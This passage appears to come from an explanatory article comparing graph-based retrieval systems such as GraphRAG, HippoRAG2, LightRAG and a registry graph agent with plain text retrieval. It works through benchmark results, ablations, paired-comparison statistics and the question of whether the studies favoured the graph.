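| Plain retrieval, equal tokens | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |

Han and colleagues conclude that input length can't explain all the differences. That is true of questions about time, where the graph system keeps a lead of 5.3 points, but its overall lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 0.2.

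Relationships can still be a good use of a limited budget. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) set equal limits on items and tokens for questions from HotpotQA. Following relationships recovered the complete evidence much more often than adding passages from a ranked list. The experiment did not generate answers, so it did not measure their correctness.

If two systems differ in several components, the evaluator can't tell which component caused the difference in scores. *GraphContainer* (An, Hyun and Kim, 2026) therefore tested all six combinations of three graph-building methods and two retrievers, using the same model to answer each time. Two of the methods were the language-model pipelines of LightRAG and HippoRAG, and the third linked documents with similar embeddings. A judge compared the answers, presented in both orders, on French-language statutes and on scientific texts.

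With the retriever held constant, the simple graph beat HippoRAG's graph in 63–71% of comparisons and LightRAG's in 88–96%. With the graph held constant, the better retriever won 50–62% of comparisons. The choice of graph therefore mattered more than the choice of retriever. However, changing the graph probably also changed the text that the model read, since the simple graph links whole documents and LightRAG's graph links entities with short descriptions. An and colleagues would have to rerun the simple graph without its links to find out whether the links helped.

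### What 60 questions can detect

Because both systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Here are invented results for 60 questions:

| | System B correct | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System A correct** | 38 | 4 |
| **System A wrong** | 10 | 8 |

System A is right on 42 questions (70%) and system B on 48 (80%). The 46 questions on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so the difference comes from the other 14. Let b be the number that only system B got right, c the number that only system A got right, and n the number of questions:

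```
difference     = (b − c) / n                 = (10 − 4) / 60      = 0.10
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n   = √(14 − 0.6) / 60   = 0.061
```

The 95% interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 · 0.061, or −0.02 to 0.22. It includes zero, so these results don't show that system B is better. Ignoring the pairing would give a wider interval, from −0.05 to 0.25.

For a 95% interval to have an 80% chance of excluding zero, the true difference between the systems has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the interval plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). If the systems disagree on 14 of 60 questions, 2.8 standard errors is a difference of about 0.16, or ten questions. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a true difference of 0.10 would take about 175 questions, and detecting one of 0.05 would take about 720.

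The interval reflects only the random choice of questions, not the judge's errors or variation between runs. It is also too narrow if many questions come from one template, because a system tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

### The Swiss registry study

Capozzi and Helbing compared seven systems on their 60 handwritten questions about the Swiss company register. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and GPT-5 scored them from 0 to 1. Three systems searched the text of the notices by embedding, by keyword or by both. The full graph agent had three components that the reduced versions lacked one at a time:

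- **Router:** a first model call that classifies the question and restricts the agent to suitable tools.
- **Retries:** a loop that lets the agent react to a failed or incomplete search, up to four rounds in all.
- **Extracted nodes:** the people and companies that a language model found in the notices' free text.

The table also shows how often the context contained some of the evidence, and how often it did so and the answer was substantially correct:

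| System | Correctness | Full agent's lead (95% interval) | Evidence in context | Evidence and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.14 | 0.69 (0.57 to 0.79) | 28% | 7% |
| Keyword search | 0.24 | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.70) | 30% | 13% |
| Both searches | 0.26 | 0.57 (0.44 to 0.68) | 53% | 17% |
| Agent without extracted nodes | 0.55 | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.39) | 78% | 48% |
| Agent without retries | 0.55 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.39) | 58% | 55% |
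| Agent without router | 0.71 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 85% | 68% |
| Full agent | 0.83 | – | 95% | 80% |

The widths of these intervals imply that differences of about 0.12 to 0.17 could be detected reliably with 60 questions. The full agent beat the best text search by 0.57, a far larger difference.

Removing the retries and removing the extracted nodes lowered correctness equally, but for different reasons. Without retries, the agent found evidence for only 58% of the questions but answered almost all of those correctly, so the loss came from retrieval. Without extracted nodes, it found some evidence for 78% but answered only about 60% of those correctly. The evidence check is based on overlap with the reference, such as a name or a date, so the agent may have found the right company without the person the question asked about.

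The evidence for the router is weaker. On the 300 questions generated from the graph, the agent without a router scored slightly higher on answer relevance (0.74 against 0.69) and completeness (0.58 against 0.57), but the intervals for both differences include zero. Capozzi and Helbing say the router makes the agent more reliable, because retrieval problems affected 28% of the questions without it and 7% with it. But they used different rules to detect these problems in the full agent and in the reduced versions, which may explain part of the gap.

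When Capozzi and Helbing raised the number of notices retrieved by the embedding search from 5 to 20, correctness rose only from 0.08 to 0.11, while faithfulness stayed between 0.86 and 0.89. The model mostly based its answers on the notices it received, but those notices did not contain the correct answers.

### Whether the study favoured the graph

Many of the 60 questions that Capozzi and Helbing wrote concern a person's connections to companies. Answering them requires matching different spellings of a name and following links between notices, which the graph was built to support. The answers appear in the notices and registry fields, so a text system could in principle have found them. Questions about the wording of a single notice might have produced a much smaller gap.

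The 300 questions generated from the graph favour it more strongly. At least one asks for people by their internal database identifiers, which no notice contains. On this set, the full agent scored 0.57 for completeness and the combined text search scored 0.09, but because of this bias the gap is poor evidence of what users would gain.

The text systems were also weak baselines. Their embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is small and was trained mainly on English text, but the notices are in German, French and Italian. Capozzi and Helbing chose it because they had to embed more than half a million documents. The graph contains about 2.18 million events, so it is unclear whether both kinds of system could search the same notices. None of the text systems reranked its results or could try again after a failed search.

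The agent without retries is a fairer comparison for the text systems, and it still scored about twice as high on correctness as the best of them (0.55 against 0.26). This suggests that graph access helped, though the agent also had a router and a search tool that tolerates misspelt names. To isolate the graph's effect, one could give the same agent text search tools, allow it the same number of attempts, and have people outside the project write the questions.

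### Results by question type

GraphRAG-Bench, the benchmark from *When to use Graphs in RAG*, sorts its questions into four types: finding a fact, reasoning over several facts, summarising, and creative tasks. Its texts are novels from before the 20th century and medical guidelines. The table gives the answer accuracy of plain retrieval with reranking and three of the seven graph systems, in percent:

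| Texts and system | Fact | Reasoning | Summary | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, plain retrieval | 60.9 | 42.9 | 51.3 | 38.3 |
| Novels, HippoRAG2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 48.3 |
| Novels, Microsoft's GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 64.4 | 39.1 |
| Novels, LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 23.8 |
| Medical, plain retrieval | 64.7 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
| Medical, HippoRAG2 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 68.1 |
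| Medical, Microsoft's GraphRAG | 38.6 | 47.0 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| Medical, LightRAG | 63.3 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

On single facts, plain retrieval does about as well as the best graph system. On reasoning questions, HippoRAG2 beats plain retrieval by 10.5 points on the novels but only 3.3 on the medical texts. Extra text can't explain much of the lead on the novels, because HippoRAG2's prompts there averaged about 1,010 tokens and plain retrieval's about 880. Microsoft's GraphRAG trails plain retrieval on all four types of medical question, so these results don't show that graph systems in general are better at reasoning.

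Two features of the benchmark may favor the graph systems. It tests seven of them, which raises the chance that the best one beats plain retrieval by luck. The researchers also based the questions on subgraphs they had extracted from the texts, and the harder questions drew on more connected evidence.

Han and colleagues used public question sets, most of which predate these systems. The table gives F1 for Natural Questions and HotpotQA and accuracy for MultiHop-RAG and NovelQA, in percent, with Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model:

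| What the system retrieves | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | NovelQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 57.1 |
| Relationships only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | – |
| Relationships and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
| Entities and their surroundings (Microsoft's GraphRAG, local) | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 53.0 |
| Text passages found through a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 56.5 |

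The graph helps most on HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG, whose questions need several facts, but HippoRAG2 leads plain retrieval there by only about 3 points. On the multi-step questions in NovelQA, the two methods score nearly the same (47.8% and 47.3%). Retrieving only relationships scores 26 to 35 points lower than retrieving plain text, partly because about a third of the answer entities were missing from the graphs for Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

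That gap might not appear with a company's own database. In these tests, a language model extracted the graph from the text, so the text contained everything in the graph and more. If the graph is the original record, there may be no fuller text to search.

Systems with similar average accuracy can also differ widely in which questions they answer correctly. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of the questions were answered correctly only by the local version of Microsoft's GraphRAG, and another 11.6% only by plain retrieval. With that much disagreement, it would take about 4,900 questions to detect the 2-point difference in accuracy reliably. The disagreement is more useful to a developer than the difference, because each method finds answers that the other misses. When Han and colleagues gave a larger model the context from both methods, its accuracy was 6.4% higher than with the better single method.

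A small gain in score can require many more tokens. On questions about long conversations, HippoRAG2 scored 52.5% and plain retrieval 51.1%, but HippoRAG2 used 17.4 million tokens in total, compared with 4.9 million for plain retrieval. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) reports a better way of handling context that reduces token use by 19–53% in graph systems and agents.

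### When the winner depends on the measure

In each of these comparisons, one measure favours the graph system and another favours text search:

| Comparison | Favours the graph | Favours text search |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of novels, HippoRAG2 and plain retrieval | Accuracy: 64.1% against 51.3% | Evidence coverage: 70.8% against 83.6% |
| Creative tasks on novels, HippoRAG2 and plain retrieval | Accuracy: 48.3% against 38.3% | Evidence coverage: 31.0% against 40.0% |
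| 300 registry questions, full agent and keyword search | Answer relevance: 0.69 against 0.05 | Faithfulness: 0.90 against 0.98 |

On the registry questions, keyword search gave no answer to 282 of 300, so its high faithfulness score is no reason to prefer it. For the novels, a reader who wants a complete summary may prefer plain retrieval, while one who wants few statements beyond the reference may prefer HippoRAG2. Similarly, in judged summaries, Microsoft's global search tends to win on diversity and plain retrieval on comprehensiveness, even when the results are averaged over both answer orders.

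Comparisons from the second half of 2026 have not settled the matter, partly because they measure different things. *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (2026) tested embedding search and GraphRAG with three answering models. Embedding search's answers were closer in wording to the references, scoring 0.29–0.37 compared with 0.15–0.26 for GraphRAG. This measure may favour systems that retrieve original text, but embedding search also had a lower hallucination risk (under 0.01, compared with about 0.1).

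Microsoft's *Foundry IQ Knowledge Graph*, a product announcement from November 2026, reports the opposite advantage. Adding a knowledge graph improved evidence recall by 43% and used 52% fewer tokens than RAG alone. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they describe retrieval, so a customer would still need to measure whether the answers became more correct.
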